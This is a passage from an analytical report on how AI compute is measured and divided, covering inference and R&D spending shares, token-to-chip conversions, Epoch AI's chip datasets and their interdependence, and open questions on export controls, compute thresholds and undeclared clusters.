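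OpenRouter's traffic is also a small and unusual sample. *State of AI*, published by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025, covers 100 trillion tokens of that traffic, which Google's API now handles in a little over two days. Developers use a marketplace partly to switch between models and find cheap ones, whereas a large company that has settled on a model is more likely to buy from the model's developer or through its usual cloud provider. OpenRouter's rankings are therefore better evidence of what price-conscious developers are trying than of where the world's inference compute goes.

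Developers can see all their own traffic, but their studies concentrate on what people use the models for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) draws on OpenAI's internal data and reports that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 26 messages per user a week. The study covers consumer accounts but leaves out business accounts and the API. It also counts messages instead of tokens, so a one-line reply and ten minutes of reasoning count the same. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, gives the share of conversations devoted to each kind of task, but these shares can't be converted into compute without a total.

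### Energy per query

Two companies have published figures for the energy a typical query uses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, but did not explain how OpenAI had calculated this. Google published its figure two months later and explained its method in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. The paper estimates that the median text prompt in the Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours, including the energy for cooling and idle reserve machines.

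Multiplying Google's median energy per prompt by the number of prompts would not give the total energy used by those prompts, because a median does not depend on how large the largest values are. If a tenth of prompts each used 100 times the median, they would use most of the energy without changing the median. The figure also excludes images, video and the API. It goes out of date quickly, since Google reported that energy per prompt fell 33-fold within a year.

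Altman's figure is an average, so it can be multiplied:

18 billion messages a week × 0.34 watt-hours ÷ 168 hours ≈ 36 megawatts

OpenAI's year-end capacity figures suggest that it had about 1.1 gigawatts in mid-2025. If half of that served inference, consumer chat would account for only about a fifteenth of that half. The rest might have gone to the API, business accounts, images and video, or stood idle outside peak hours. The average energy per query may also cover less than it appears to. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these causes contributes to the gap, so they can infer almost nothing from energy per query about how many chips a company needs for inference.

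### How OpenAI divides its compute

Spending is better evidence of the split between research and inference than usage figures are. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024 a larger share went to R&D. Transformer cites a 2025 estimate that 44% went to inference.

OpenAI's audited accounts, which became public in 2026, allow a rough check. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* first reported them, and the *Financial Times* verified the documents. The accounts put the cost of revenue (the cost of delivering what the company sells) at $2.65 billion in 2024, and TechSpot reports that it rose to $7.5 billion in 2025. Those sums are 39% and 46% of OpenAI's reported cloud compute spending in those years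 ($6.8 billion and $16.3 billion). If the cost of revenue were all inference compute, these shares would fit Epoch AI's account of both years fairly well.

Payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier, suggest a lower share for inference. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025. It booked $10.59 billion of this as R&D and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue, so cost of revenue made up 36% of the two combined. Some of the $6.05 billion may not be for compute, because OpenAI reportedly also owed Microsoft a share of its sales. But OpenAI booked another $527 million as sales and marketing, which may include the cost of serving free ChatGPT users. The evidence for 2025 therefore puts inference's share somewhere between a third and a half.

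Epoch AI has comparable figures for three other developers.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The Chinese companies' numbers come from their share prospectuses. Anthropic's come from press reports, and its later prospectus suggests these numbers were slightly low. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives revenue in the last quarter of 2025 as 0.69 times the cost of compute and infrastructure. Revenue that quarter was $2.04 billion, so the cost was about $3.0 billion and the total for the year was about $7.3 billion instead of $6.8 billion. If the extra amount, about $0.5 billion, all went to R&D, the inference share was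 37%. If it all went to inference, the share was 44%.

Sacra points out that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense of $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026 covers more than serving customers. The best financial disclosure yet from a leading developer therefore still doesn't give the cost of inference.

These shares measure spending, not operations, and they follow accounting categories. Generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning uses chips in the same way as answering a customer, but the company books it as R&D, and would presumably do the same for an agent that helps its own researchers. The accounts therefore probably understate the share of chips running finished or nearly finished models.

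### From tokens to chips

Suppose a company announces that it processes one quadrillion tokens a month, and a researcher wants to know how many chips that takes. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the calculation is:

H100e = tokens per second × 2 × active parameters ÷ (H100 peak speed × utilization)

A quadrillion tokens a month is 386 million a second. With 100 billion active parameters and 10% utilization:

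386 million × 2 × 100 billion ÷ (1,979 trillion × 0.1) ≈ 390,000 H100e

Little evidence supports the assumptions about active parameters and utilization. The leading closed developers don't publish their models' active parameter counts, and most serve several models of different sizes. Utilization depends on how many users share each chip, how long their prompts are and how much capacity the operator keeps in reserve.

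| Active parameters | Utilization | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 30% | 26,000 |
| 100 billion | 10% | 390,000 |
| 500 billion | 5% | 3.9 million |

The highest estimate is 150 times the lowest. Model size accounts for a factor of 25 and utilization for a factor of 6. By comparison, Epoch AI's widest interval for a single developer's total compute, for Meta's laboratory, spans a factor of less than three.

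By the same calculation, the 1.3 quadrillion tokens Google announced in October 2025 would have needed between 34,000 and 5.1 million H100e, with a central figure of about 510,000. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100e at the end of that year, including the chips that served its models. The top of the range is therefore impossible, but the token count is consistent with inference taking anywhere from 2% of DeepMind's compute to nearly all of it. The central figure implies a share of about a third, but this only reflects the calculation's assumptions.

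A developer could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the average number of active parameters, weighted by tokens. It would be reluctant to, because rivals could use that number to estimate its costs. Publishing the share of its chips that serve customers would help researchers more and reveal less about its models.

### Why rated speed is a poor guide

Another weakness of the conversion is that it measures chips by their arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20, its weaker chip for China, is rated at 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a seventh of the H100's speed. But the H20 has more memory, 96 gigabytes to the H100's 80, and reads it faster, at 4 terabytes a second instead of 3.35.

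For a single user of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits, memory bandwidth limits an H100 to 48 tokens a second and an H20 to 57, so the H20 is about a fifth faster. With more users, the H20 reaches its compute limit at about 37, when it generates about 2,100 tokens a second in total. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users and can in principle reach 14,000 tokens a second.

After loading the model, a single H20 has 26 gigabytes of memory left for users' conversations and a single H100 has 10, so the H100 may run out of memory before it can use its extra speed. Linking several chips eases this limit.

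The H100 processes prompts much faster than the H20, because a chip processes a prompt's tokens together and arithmetic is the bottleneck. A 10,000-token document takes at least 4.7 seconds on an H20 and 0.7 seconds on an H100. The better chip for a service depends on its mix of prompt processing and text generation, which companies don't publish either.

These differences also make it wrong to assume the same utilization for every chip. With 16 users in the example above, the H100 would run at about 5% of its rated speed and the H20 at about 43%, and the H20 would produce more tokens.

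China's stock of H20s shows how much the choice of measure matters for policy. The H20s that Chinese companies had bought by April 2025 are equivalent to 224,000 H100s by rated speed, but to 1.8 million by memory bandwidth, eight times as many. The lower figure better indicates how large a model those chips could train, while the higher one is closer to their capacity for generating long answers for a few users at a time.

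### Use inside companies and on private machines

Developers also run models for their own staff, sometimes before release. Google's API rate covers only customers, and a company's employees would add little to a count of app users, even if each ran hundreds of agents. An outsider would have to find this internal use in the R&D half of the budget, where it is mixed with training and experiments.

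A company can run many AI agents on few chips. Anthropic's 950 biology agents used about 2,800 tokens a second in total, which would take roughly three H100s on the central assumptions above and 28 on the most demanding ones. A tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could run between 6 million and 60 million agents at that pace. Each agent read and wrote only about three tokens a second, perhaps because it spent much of its time waiting for searches and other programs, so busier agents would need more computing power. Even so, a company could increase its use of AI researchers a thousandfold without the change appearing in data on chips, buildings or electricity.

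Open-weight models leave even less of a record once someone has downloaded them. Download counts don't measure use, because one company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while an automated test may download it every night without ever sending it a prompt. The largest of these models need powerful hardware, but not necessarily enough to trigger energy reporting. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each. Five servers with eight H100s each would hold it, with some memory to spare. They would fit in an ordinary server room and draw about 58 kilowatts, roughly a ninth of the level at which a European data center has to report its energy use.

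Smaller models can run on laptops. Hugging Face describes programmers turning to their own machines as the cost of tokens rises, and calls this growing use understudied. Apple's laptop chips are popular for running models but are missing from Epoch AI's chip sales data. They are slow compared with data center chips, so they probably add little to the world's total computing power, but nobody has a good estimate of how much inference they do.

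The best evidence on the use of open models comes from companies that host them for others. Open models handled about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter, a model marketplace, by late 2025. That figure probably overstates their share of the whole market because OpenRouter attracts people looking for cheap models, though it also omits everyone who runs a model privately. Some open models are also used under other names. Cursor, a programming software company, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot may not know how many tokens its models produce on other companies' chips.

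## How far the different kinds of evidence agree

Researchers can count AI chips by who bought them, who owns them, who uses them, or which buildings hold them. Each count covers part of the same stock of hardware, so comparing counts for the same date shows how much is missing from each.

### An account for the end of 2025

| Chips at the end of 2025 | H100e | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 million | |
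| Sold to owners that Epoch AI identifies | 16.8 million | 3.2 million of those sold |
| Running, if installation takes three months | 16 million | 4 million of those sold |
| At known sites | 6.9 million | 9.1 million of those running |
| Used by the five leading developers | 6.1 million | 9.9 million of those running |

The rows overlap, so nobody should add them up. A chip at xAI's site in Memphis is in all five.

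About 14.2 million of the 16.8 million H100e belong to the five hyperscalers, which own 71% of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's estimate. Chinese companies have about 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production. CoreWeave has 850,000, including chips that did not yet have power, and xAI has 550,000. The other 3.2 million in the world total are spread among smaller cloud companies, Tesla and many others. This remainder already includes smuggled chips, so adding Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e to the world total would count them twice. Counting them under China instead leaves about 2.5 million without a known owner.

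The number of chips running is assumed rather than measured. Epoch AI says detailed evidence on installation delays is lacking, and its own figures differ. In May 2026 it estimated that Google had about 4 million of its 5 million H100e running, assuming a delay of one quarter. Its September user estimates allow for delays of half a quarter to two quarters and put Google at 3.4 million. If the same 69% were running worldwide, the total would be 13.8 million instead of 16 million. Delays also vary from chip to chip. If two thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start at once, an estimate that assumes a year's wait for all of them would leave out many of the newest chips, which are the most numerous when sales are growing fast.

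Globaia (2026) converted Epoch AI's data on 86 known sites into monthly totals, which give 6.9 million H100e and 7.5 gigawatts of IT power for January 1, 2026. That is 43% of the chips running, assuming a three-month delay, or 35% of those sold. The total is probably somewhat too high, because Globaia's *The Build-out* draws a straight line between the dates on which Epoch AI assessed each site. At Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, in northern China, Epoch AI recorded 16,000 H100e on December 23 and 32,000 on January 3, when it expected three more buildings to open. The line gives 29,000 for January 1. If such lines typically span six months and the new chips all start at the end, the true total would be close to Globaia's figure for three months earlier, 5.1 million.

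Small sites, older buildings and places that Epoch AI has not yet found probably hold many of the 9.1 million H100e outside known sites. When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it had located 2.5 million H100e at 13 sites. The September 2026 version puts 5.8 million at known sites in November 2025, so ten months of searching more than doubled the figure. Some of the missing H100e are in China, which has only three of the 86 sites in the database. But China had only about 1.9 million H100e in total, including smuggled chips, equal to a fifth of the 9.1 million. Unannounced private clusters must also hold some, though nobody can say how many.

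The 9.9 million H100e that the five developers did not use are easier to divide, at least roughly. Google and Meta used about 2.7 million outside their AI laboratories, for purposes such as recommending posts and advertisements or renting to cloud customers. Microsoft may have used up to 400,000 to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, and China had up to 1.9 million. That leaves about 5 million for smaller developers, openly available models, image and video generation, scientific work and everything else. The true figure is probably higher, because the deductions include chips that Anthropic rents from Google, which are already in Anthropic's total, and some of China's chips that were not yet running.

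The developers' total is also quite uncertain. The lower ends of the five 90% intervals add up to 4.3 million H100e (27% of the chips running), and the upper ends add up to 8.8 million (55%). It is unlikely that all five estimates are wrong in the same direction by that much, unless the same mistake affects them all.

### How the estimates depend on one another

Epoch AI's datasets share inputs. The table lists what each one takes from the others and what evidence it has of its own.

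| Dataset | Taken from other datasets | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Amazon's chips, from site estimates until March 2026 | Company revenue, reported prices, company statements |
| Chip owners | Chip totals from sales, xAI's chips from sites | Nvidia's statements about customers, analysts' estimates, capital spending |
| Chip users | Google's and Meta's chips from owners, OpenAI's mix of chips from sales, xAI's chips from sites | OpenAI's power figures, cloud spending, securities filings |
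| Sites | Types of chip from owners, coverage from sales | Satellite images, permits, company statements |
| Chip components | Number of chips from sales | Revenue and capacity of memory makers and TSMC |

Some of the agreement is automatic. The ownership figures add up to the sales total because Epoch AI divides that total among owners. The estimate for Anthropic is also partly circular. Epoch AI uses the size of Amazon's Indiana site to judge what share of Anthropic's power feeds Trainium2 chips, then cites the chips at that site as support for the result. The check still has some value because the total power figure comes from OpenAI's memo, not the site.

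The datasets also rely on the same outside analysts. Besides chip prices and Huawei's sales, SemiAnalysis supplies Epoch AI with hyperscalers' discount, rental prices, and evidence on how Google and Meta divide their compute. Omdia's figures help determine who bought Nvidia's chips. They are almost the only evidence on who bought AMD's, and Epoch AI says it is "not sure how reliable this single source is". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that its estimates rely heavily on the work that analysts share publicly and are no substitute for the analysts' paid research.

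Shared inputs can make a comparison either more or less reliable. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, its figures for Microsoft and Meta are both too high, but the ratio between them may still be right. Two owners' uncertainty intervals can therefore overlap even when there is little doubt about which owns more.

### Following a wrong price through the chain

Epoch AI's price ranges for Nvidia's Blackwell chips average out at roughly $39,000 per chip. Suppose the true average through October 2025 was $33,000. The same revenue would then have bought more chips than the 2.54 million that Epoch AI estimated:

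2.54 million × $39,000 ÷ $33,000 ≈ 3.0 million chips

This is the number Nvidia disclosed, so an error of this size is quite possible. At 2.53 H100e per chip, the missing 460,000 chips amount to about 1.2 million H100e, which would raise the world total of running chips from 16 million to about 17 million H100e.

In the ownership data, about 60% of the missing chips would go to the hyperscalers, in line with their share of Nvidia's sales. Microsoft would gain about 260,000 H100e. The estimates for xAI and CoreWeave would hardly change, because they are based on the power or chip counts of actual facilities. Nearly all of the other 40% would therefore go to the unnamed owners, whose total would rise by about 15%.

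The developers' figures would change much less. Epoch AI calculates OpenAI's chips from its electricity, so a price error affects only the assumed mix of chips. More Blackwells in that mix would raise the estimate for OpenAI by about 2%. The estimates for Meta's and Google's laboratories would rise by less than 100,000 H100e combined, since the laboratories get only part of their parent companies' Nvidia chips. The five developers' share of the chips running would fall from 38% to about 36%.

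The estimate of a site's power would stay the same, because it is based on cooling equipment and permits. The estimate of its computing power might rise slightly if Epoch AI assumed it held more Blackwell chips. But the share of the world's chips at known sites would fall from 43% to about 41%, even though no building had changed.

Comparing the datasets before Nvidia's disclosure would not have revealed the error, because only a figure from outside the chain could expose it. The owners' holdings would still have added up to the sales total, the site coverage would have looked reasonable, and the supply of memory and packaging would have been enough for either number.

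A real example is Epoch AI's overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, worth about 720,000 H100e. Amazon's two sites for Anthropic would have seemed to confirm the estimate, because it was based on them. Epoch AI corrected the figure in March 2026, two weeks before releasing the ownership data, so the error did not affect the published figures for Amazon's holdings.

### Relying on one nonprofit

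Epoch AI produces all five datasets in the table and made the most recent estimate of chip smuggling. It also hosts the cluster dataset that Pilz and colleagues began as a separate project.

This concentration has advantages. The datasets use the same unit and mostly the same chip specifications, which makes an account like the one above possible. Epoch AI lets anyone download the data and publishes code for many of its models. It gives intervals for most estimates and keeps a public record of corrections, including embarrassing ones. Commercial trackers rarely offer any of this. The price example above was possible only because Epoch AI publishes its price ranges and explains how each dataset uses the others.

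One wrong assumption can affect every dataset, and the few people who could notice it are often already involved in the work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) thanks Konstantin Pilz, who led the cluster study, and Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the earlier smuggling estimate, for their feedback. Their advice probably improved the data, but it makes their own estimates less independent of Epoch AI's.

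Reused data can also look like independent confirmation. Globaia's chart has its own design, satellite pictures and monthly totals, but every figure in it comes from Epoch AI, so a policy paper that cited both would be citing the same source twice.

Several of these series could also stop at once if Epoch AI lost its funding or changed its priorities. The cluster dataset has already stopped. Epoch AI also sells custom research and advice, and its clients could include companies whose chips it counts. Published code makes it hard for a client to change an estimate unnoticed, but it does less to stop a client from influencing which questions Epoch AI studies.

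There seem to be no full replications, but a few outsiders have made their own estimates. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put production in 2023 at around 1 million H100e. It relied largely on Nvidia's revenue and its biggest customers' share of it, the same kind of evidence Epoch AI uses. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, instead modeled supply-chain bottlenecks. It put the world's stock at about 10 million H100e in March 2025 and projected growth of 2.25-fold a year. That implies about 18 million by the end of the year, only 10% below Epoch AI's figure. The match is partly luck, because Epoch AI estimates that the stock grew faster, tripling during 2025.

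### Which findings have independent support

The number of Nvidia chips is the best-supported figure, because the estimate based on revenue and prices is close to the count Nvidia's chief executive gave. However, only the Blackwell part of that comparison is an independent test.

The world total of about 20 million H100e is less certain, because it includes Google's chips, for which no company has published a count. Supplies of memory and packaging rule out a much higher number. Electricity sets only a loose limit. Epoch AI calculates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the chips it tracked would draw over 10 gigawatts, and that servers, cooling and other equipment would roughly double that. All the world's data centers averaged 47 gigawatts in 2024, so electricity data would show that the sales estimate is too high only if it were at least twice the true figure.

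Two fairly separate methods, one based on power and one on cloud spending, also support the estimate for OpenAI. For xAI's Memphis sites, company statements, a share prospectus and satellite images agree, although much of this information originally came from the company.

Cluster announcements, ownership data and satellite images all indicate that the United States has far more computing power than China, which has only about 14% of the world's total even under the highest estimate of chip smuggling. These sources miss different things, and no plausible error in chip prices would reverse the result. The size of the lead is much less certain, especially if Chinese companies rent many chips abroad.

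Other widely quoted figures depend mainly on one kind of evidence:

- Google's position as the largest owner depends on a model of what its TPUs cost and which generations it bought. The January 2026 revision to that model added about a million H100e. Without it, Google would have had about 4 million, probably still more than Microsoft.
- The estimate for Anthropic depends on a competitor's memo, though Amazon's sites independently support a much lower minimum.
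- The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory depend on guesses about how their parent companies divide their chips.
- The estimate of smuggled chips depends on assumptions about how many cases investigators detect and how much each vendor sells.

The finding that the five developers used less than half of the world's AI compute has mixed support. It combines well-supported figures for OpenAI and xAI with weak ones for the other three, and it depends on the installation delay. With a three-month delay, the five would have needed about 8 million H100e to reach half, 30% more than their combined median. With a six-month delay, a much smaller underestimate would overturn the finding.

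## Questions that public data cannot answer

Some questions in compute governance would stay open even if every public dataset were accurate. The obstacle differs from question to question, and a simple test shows which one applies.

Researchers can answer a question within a known error if someone has checked an estimate against an independent figure. They can do this for the number of Nvidia chips, because Nvidia's own count showed that Epoch AI's estimate for Blackwell was 15% too low.

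Other questions have answers that are recorded but not public. A question belongs in this group if a researcher can name the record that holds the figure and the organization that keeps it. For example, OpenAI knows how much compute it used to train GPT-5, so the only obstacle is access.

If a remaining question would be unanswerable even if every company and government opened its files, nobody records the answer. This may be because nobody has counted, people disagree about what to count, or the question is about something that never happened.

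| Question | Missing figure | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Did export controls slow Chinese AI? | Chinese developers' compute, with and without the controls | The developers know what they have; nobody knows what they would have had |
| Do training-compute thresholds catch harmful models? | Training compute of the models behind serious incidents | Nobody, in most cases |
| Do developers comply with the thresholds? | Training compute of every large model | Developers, and regulators who ask |
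| How many large clusters are undeclared? | A count of clusters by size and owner | Each owner, for its own |
| Who rents from smaller cloud companies, and for what? | Customer lists and types of work | Cloud companies know the customers, but often not the work |
| How much compute goes to AI doing AI research? | Chip-hours that research agents use or direct | Developers, in part |
| How fast do owners retire chips, and how heavily do they use them? | Retirement dates and utilization | Operators, except for chips that change hands |

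### Did export controls slow Chinese AI?

This question asks how far Chinese AI is behind where it would have been without the controls. Nobody can observe a China without them, so a study needs a stand-in. A common method compares the change in China with the change in a similar group that the controls did not affect:

effect = (China after − China before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

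Public data can't show how export controls have affected the quality of Chinese AI models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That series begins after the controls of October 2022, so it provides no baseline from before them. American developers are also a poor comparison group, because they can buy chips that Nvidia isn't allowed to sell to China. It is also unclear which date to treat as the start of the change, because Washington tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, then published a broader framework in January 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the government rescinded that framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

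*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) does use a comparison group, but for a different outcome. It measures how often developers copied language-model code repositories on GitHub to work on them. Around major US policy events, the weekly number of copies rose by 0.143 per repository for China and by 0.012 for the United States. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra copy per repository every eight weeks, though more copying doesn't mean better models. The paper rightly describes the result as an association, because major AI releases also fell close to policy events. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the 2022 controls, and DeepSeek's R1 came out five days after the January 2025 framework.

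Several other influences on Chinese AI make the effect of the controls hard to isolate:

- **Stockpiles.** DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls. Chips bought before a rule can hide its effect for years.
- **Smuggled and rented chips.** Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's computing power, and nobody has a figure for chips rented abroad. A study of what the controls achieved as enforced should include both. A study of what strict enforcement would achieve has to remove them, much as a drug trial might separate patients who were prescribed a pill from those who took it.
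- **Efficiency gains.** Chinese developers might have learned to use less compute anyway, or the shortage might have pushed them to. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress in this way. If so, a study that adjusts for efficiency removes part of the effect it is trying to measure.
- **Distillation.** Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively guesses that training on the outputs of American models narrows a tenfold compute gap several times over without closing it.

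In written testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan attributed Chinese developers' compute shortage to limited capital as well as export controls. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. China's chips would have had weaknesses even without export controls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented.

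A simple model shows how much depends on the compute that Chinese developers would otherwise have had. Suppose that a model's quality depends only on its training compute and the efficiency of the methods, and that everyone learns new methods at the same time. Training compute for leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold. Together these amount to 12.6-fold growth in effective compute each year, so:

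delay in months = 12 × ln(compute without controls ÷ compute with controls) ÷ ln(12.6)

| Chinese developers' compute without controls, relative to what they have | Delay |
|---|---|
| The same | 0 months |
| 3 times as much | 5 months |
| 10 times as much | 11 months |

Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average. Export controls can't have delayed them by more than that unless Chinese models would otherwise have overtaken American ones. The controls have therefore probably delayed the best Chinese models by zero to seven months, though they could even have sped up progress if the compute shortage spurred enough efficiency gains.

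The controls may have had more effect on how widely Chinese companies can offer their models. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) notes that DeepSeek restricted access to its API after releasing R1, presumably because it lacked chips. But it also cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused. Both could be true if the idle chips belong to companies that can't run them well.

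Published assessments disagree largely because they measure different things. AI Frontiers considers what would have happened if SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had been able to buy the most advanced chipmaking machines from 2019. It concludes that controls on equipment badly held back Chinese chipmaking, while controls on chips did little to hold back Chinese models. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, examine the performance gap that the rules are designed to create between chips.

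Lawfare calls the chip controls a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while they were in force. That comparison cannot show how the gap would have changed without the controls. It might have narrowed faster or closed altogether. Anthropic credits the controls with protecting America's lead in compute but says that Chinese models are not far behind. Anthropic competes with the developers of those models, so it has an interest in keeping the controls.

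The measured effect of export controls also depends on the time frame. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that Western controls during the Cold War delayed rivals in getting technology but did not stop them. A study could correctly find a large effect after three years, and another could correctly find none after 15. Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) says the debate has already moved from whether controls can contain China to how long they can delay it.

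To better estimate the effect of export controls, researchers would need each Chinese developer's compute by quarter, including rented chips, and Nvidia's records of the Chinese orders it had to refuse. They could then compare companies within China. If the controls matter, developers with large chip stockpiles should have pulled ahead of those without. But the companies that stockpiled were probably richer and better informed to begin with, which could also explain any lead. Even with complete records, researchers would still have to make assumptions about what would have happened in China without the controls.

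### Thresholds, harm and compliance

Researchers would have to match serious incidents to the models involved, and then to those models' training compute, to find out whether a compute threshold catches the models that cause harm. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) explains that the first step fails because the incident databases run by the OECD and the Partnership on AI draw only on public sources, so they probably miss many cases, and don't record details of the model. The share of serious incidents that involve models above 10^25 operations is therefore unknown.

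Capability scores are the best substitute for data on harm, and they give reason to doubt the EU's compute threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train, less than half the threshold, and scores 145 on Epoch AI's capability index. Grok 3 took more than 80 times as much compute and scores 139. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. If the compute estimates are right, the threshold covers Grok 3 but not the more capable Kimi K2 Thinking. However, a more capable model isn't necessarily more harmful. Better evidence would require incident reports that name the exact model and a regulator able to look up its compute.

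EU regulators can find out more easily whether developers comply, because they can demand the developers' figures. Outsiders have only a rough count of 24 to 55 models above 10^25 operations in mid-2025, and they can't tell whether a developer that discloses nothing has a model above that threshold. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register large models before public release, state the compute used in every stage of training and review each entry twice a year. Such a registry would miss models that a company trains only for its own use.

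"Compute accounting", which Scher and Thiergart describe, would cover those models too. A data center would log what its chips did and then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a prohibited training run. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million hours on an H100. A site with 10,000 H100s has 88 million chip-hours a year, so it would have to account for at least 92% of them to rule out such a run.

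### Undeclared clusters and unknown tenants

A cluster counts as undeclared only if there is a system for declaring it, and the US order that would have required reports is no longer in force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks the more practical question of how many AI chips a government could not quickly locate and monitor.

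Ownership data give a starting point for estimating how many chips would be hard to locate. The five hyperscalers own most of the chips and could presumably say where theirs are. Another 3.2 million H100e, or 16% of the total at the end of 2025, have no identified owner. Some of those owners would disclose their chips' locations if a government asked, so the number that are hard to find may be much smaller. It could also be larger if some known owners refused to cooperate.

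The number of clusters is much less certain. The sites missing from Epoch AI's database need about 18 gigawatts at the central estimate. If all of that power fed Blackwell clusters just large enough for the 2023 order's reporting rule, at 41 megawatts each, there would be about 440 of them. If every missing site were smaller than that, there would be none. An international chip registry, an option Sastry and colleagues discuss, would narrow this range considerably, though it would lose track of smuggled chips.

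The best public upper bound on renting from smaller cloud companies is also the 3.2 million H100e without a named owner, plus most of CoreWeave's 850,000. This limits how much customers could be renting but doesn't identify them. The cloud companies know whom they bill, although a customer may be acting for someone else. They know less about what customers do. *On the compute governance era and what has to come after* gives the example of Netflix, which runs on Amazon's cloud even though Amazon has a competing video service. Such arrangements depend on the cloud company not looking at what its customers run.

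Reuel and colleagues note that cloud companies collect general data on customers' workloads. It is an open question whether anyone can use this data to reliably tell training from inference, especially if a customer splits its work among several accounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume officials can check how buyers use chips, detect diversion, and keep barred companies from renting equivalent compute. The controls provide no means of doing any of these things.

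### AI research by AI, and the life of a chip

Company accounts give an upper limit on how much compute could go to AI doing AI research. OpenAI spent between half and two thirds of its 2025 compute on research and development, so AI agents doing research can't have used or directed more than that share. The accounts give no useful lower limit, because a few chips can run many agents.

One difficulty in measuring agents' compute use is deciding whether to include the experiments they start. Suppose an agent uses $1 of compute to design an experiment that uses $1,000 of compute. Counting only the agent's own use gives a figure about a thousand times smaller than counting both. A developer can measure its agents' own use, but it can't calculate the larger figure even from internal data unless it also records who started each experiment. Developers could fix this by labeling jobs with that information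 and publishing the share of research chip-hours used by jobs that agents started.

The answer also affects the export-control question. Epoch AI expects that companies able to run more of the best models will increasingly use them to speed up their own research. This could widen the gap between American and Chinese AI even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

Retired chips have made little difference to the world total so far, but how heavily companies use their chips could matter far more. If the reported 80% idle rate applied to all of China's roughly 1.9 million H100e, only 380,000 would be in use. Operators can get retirement dates and utilization from their own systems, and even yearly averages from the ten largest owners would cover most of the world's chips. Those records end when an owner sells a chip, so the later life of resold and smuggled chips may not be recorded anywhere.

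### What research agendas say about data

Most of these questions appear in research agendas, but the agendas differ on whether a lack of data is the obstacle. In 2021, *Transformative AI and Compute* described the field as bottlenecked by data because developers rarely published their training compute or spending.

Later research agendas are mostly about methods. Sastry and colleagues list eight research directions, and none of them is to build a dataset. The closest is how to verify claims about compute without exposing secrets, since an inspector who counts a company's chips may learn other things. Reuel and colleagues pose five questions about assessing compute, including how to recognize a large training run from the way processors behave, and all five are about better tools or technical understanding. Reuel and colleagues also ask which properties of a system best indicate risk, and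 they doubt that training compute is always a suitable indicator. Answering that question would require data on incidents, which nobody collects.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* comes closest to the list above. It asks where the compute is, whether the United States can keep China from getting enough to build dangerous models, and whether blocking access to compute speeds up algorithmic progress. It also labels projects best suited to people inside government or inside AI companies. The question about locating chips has neither label, although governments and chip companies hold far better records than any outside researcher. McKernon and colleagues are more direct about access, writing that governments must rely on what developers choose to share.

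The emphasis on tools makes sense for a future treaty, since states might cheat and inspectors would need methods that still work if they do. It helps less in judging today's rules. Even a perfect method for classifying workloads would not reveal who rents chips in Malaysia unless a cloud company agreed to use it and report the results.

### Are rough estimates enough?

A policymaker could reasonably object that governments seldom need exact numbers. If a decision would be the same at both ends of a range, narrowing the range would not change it.

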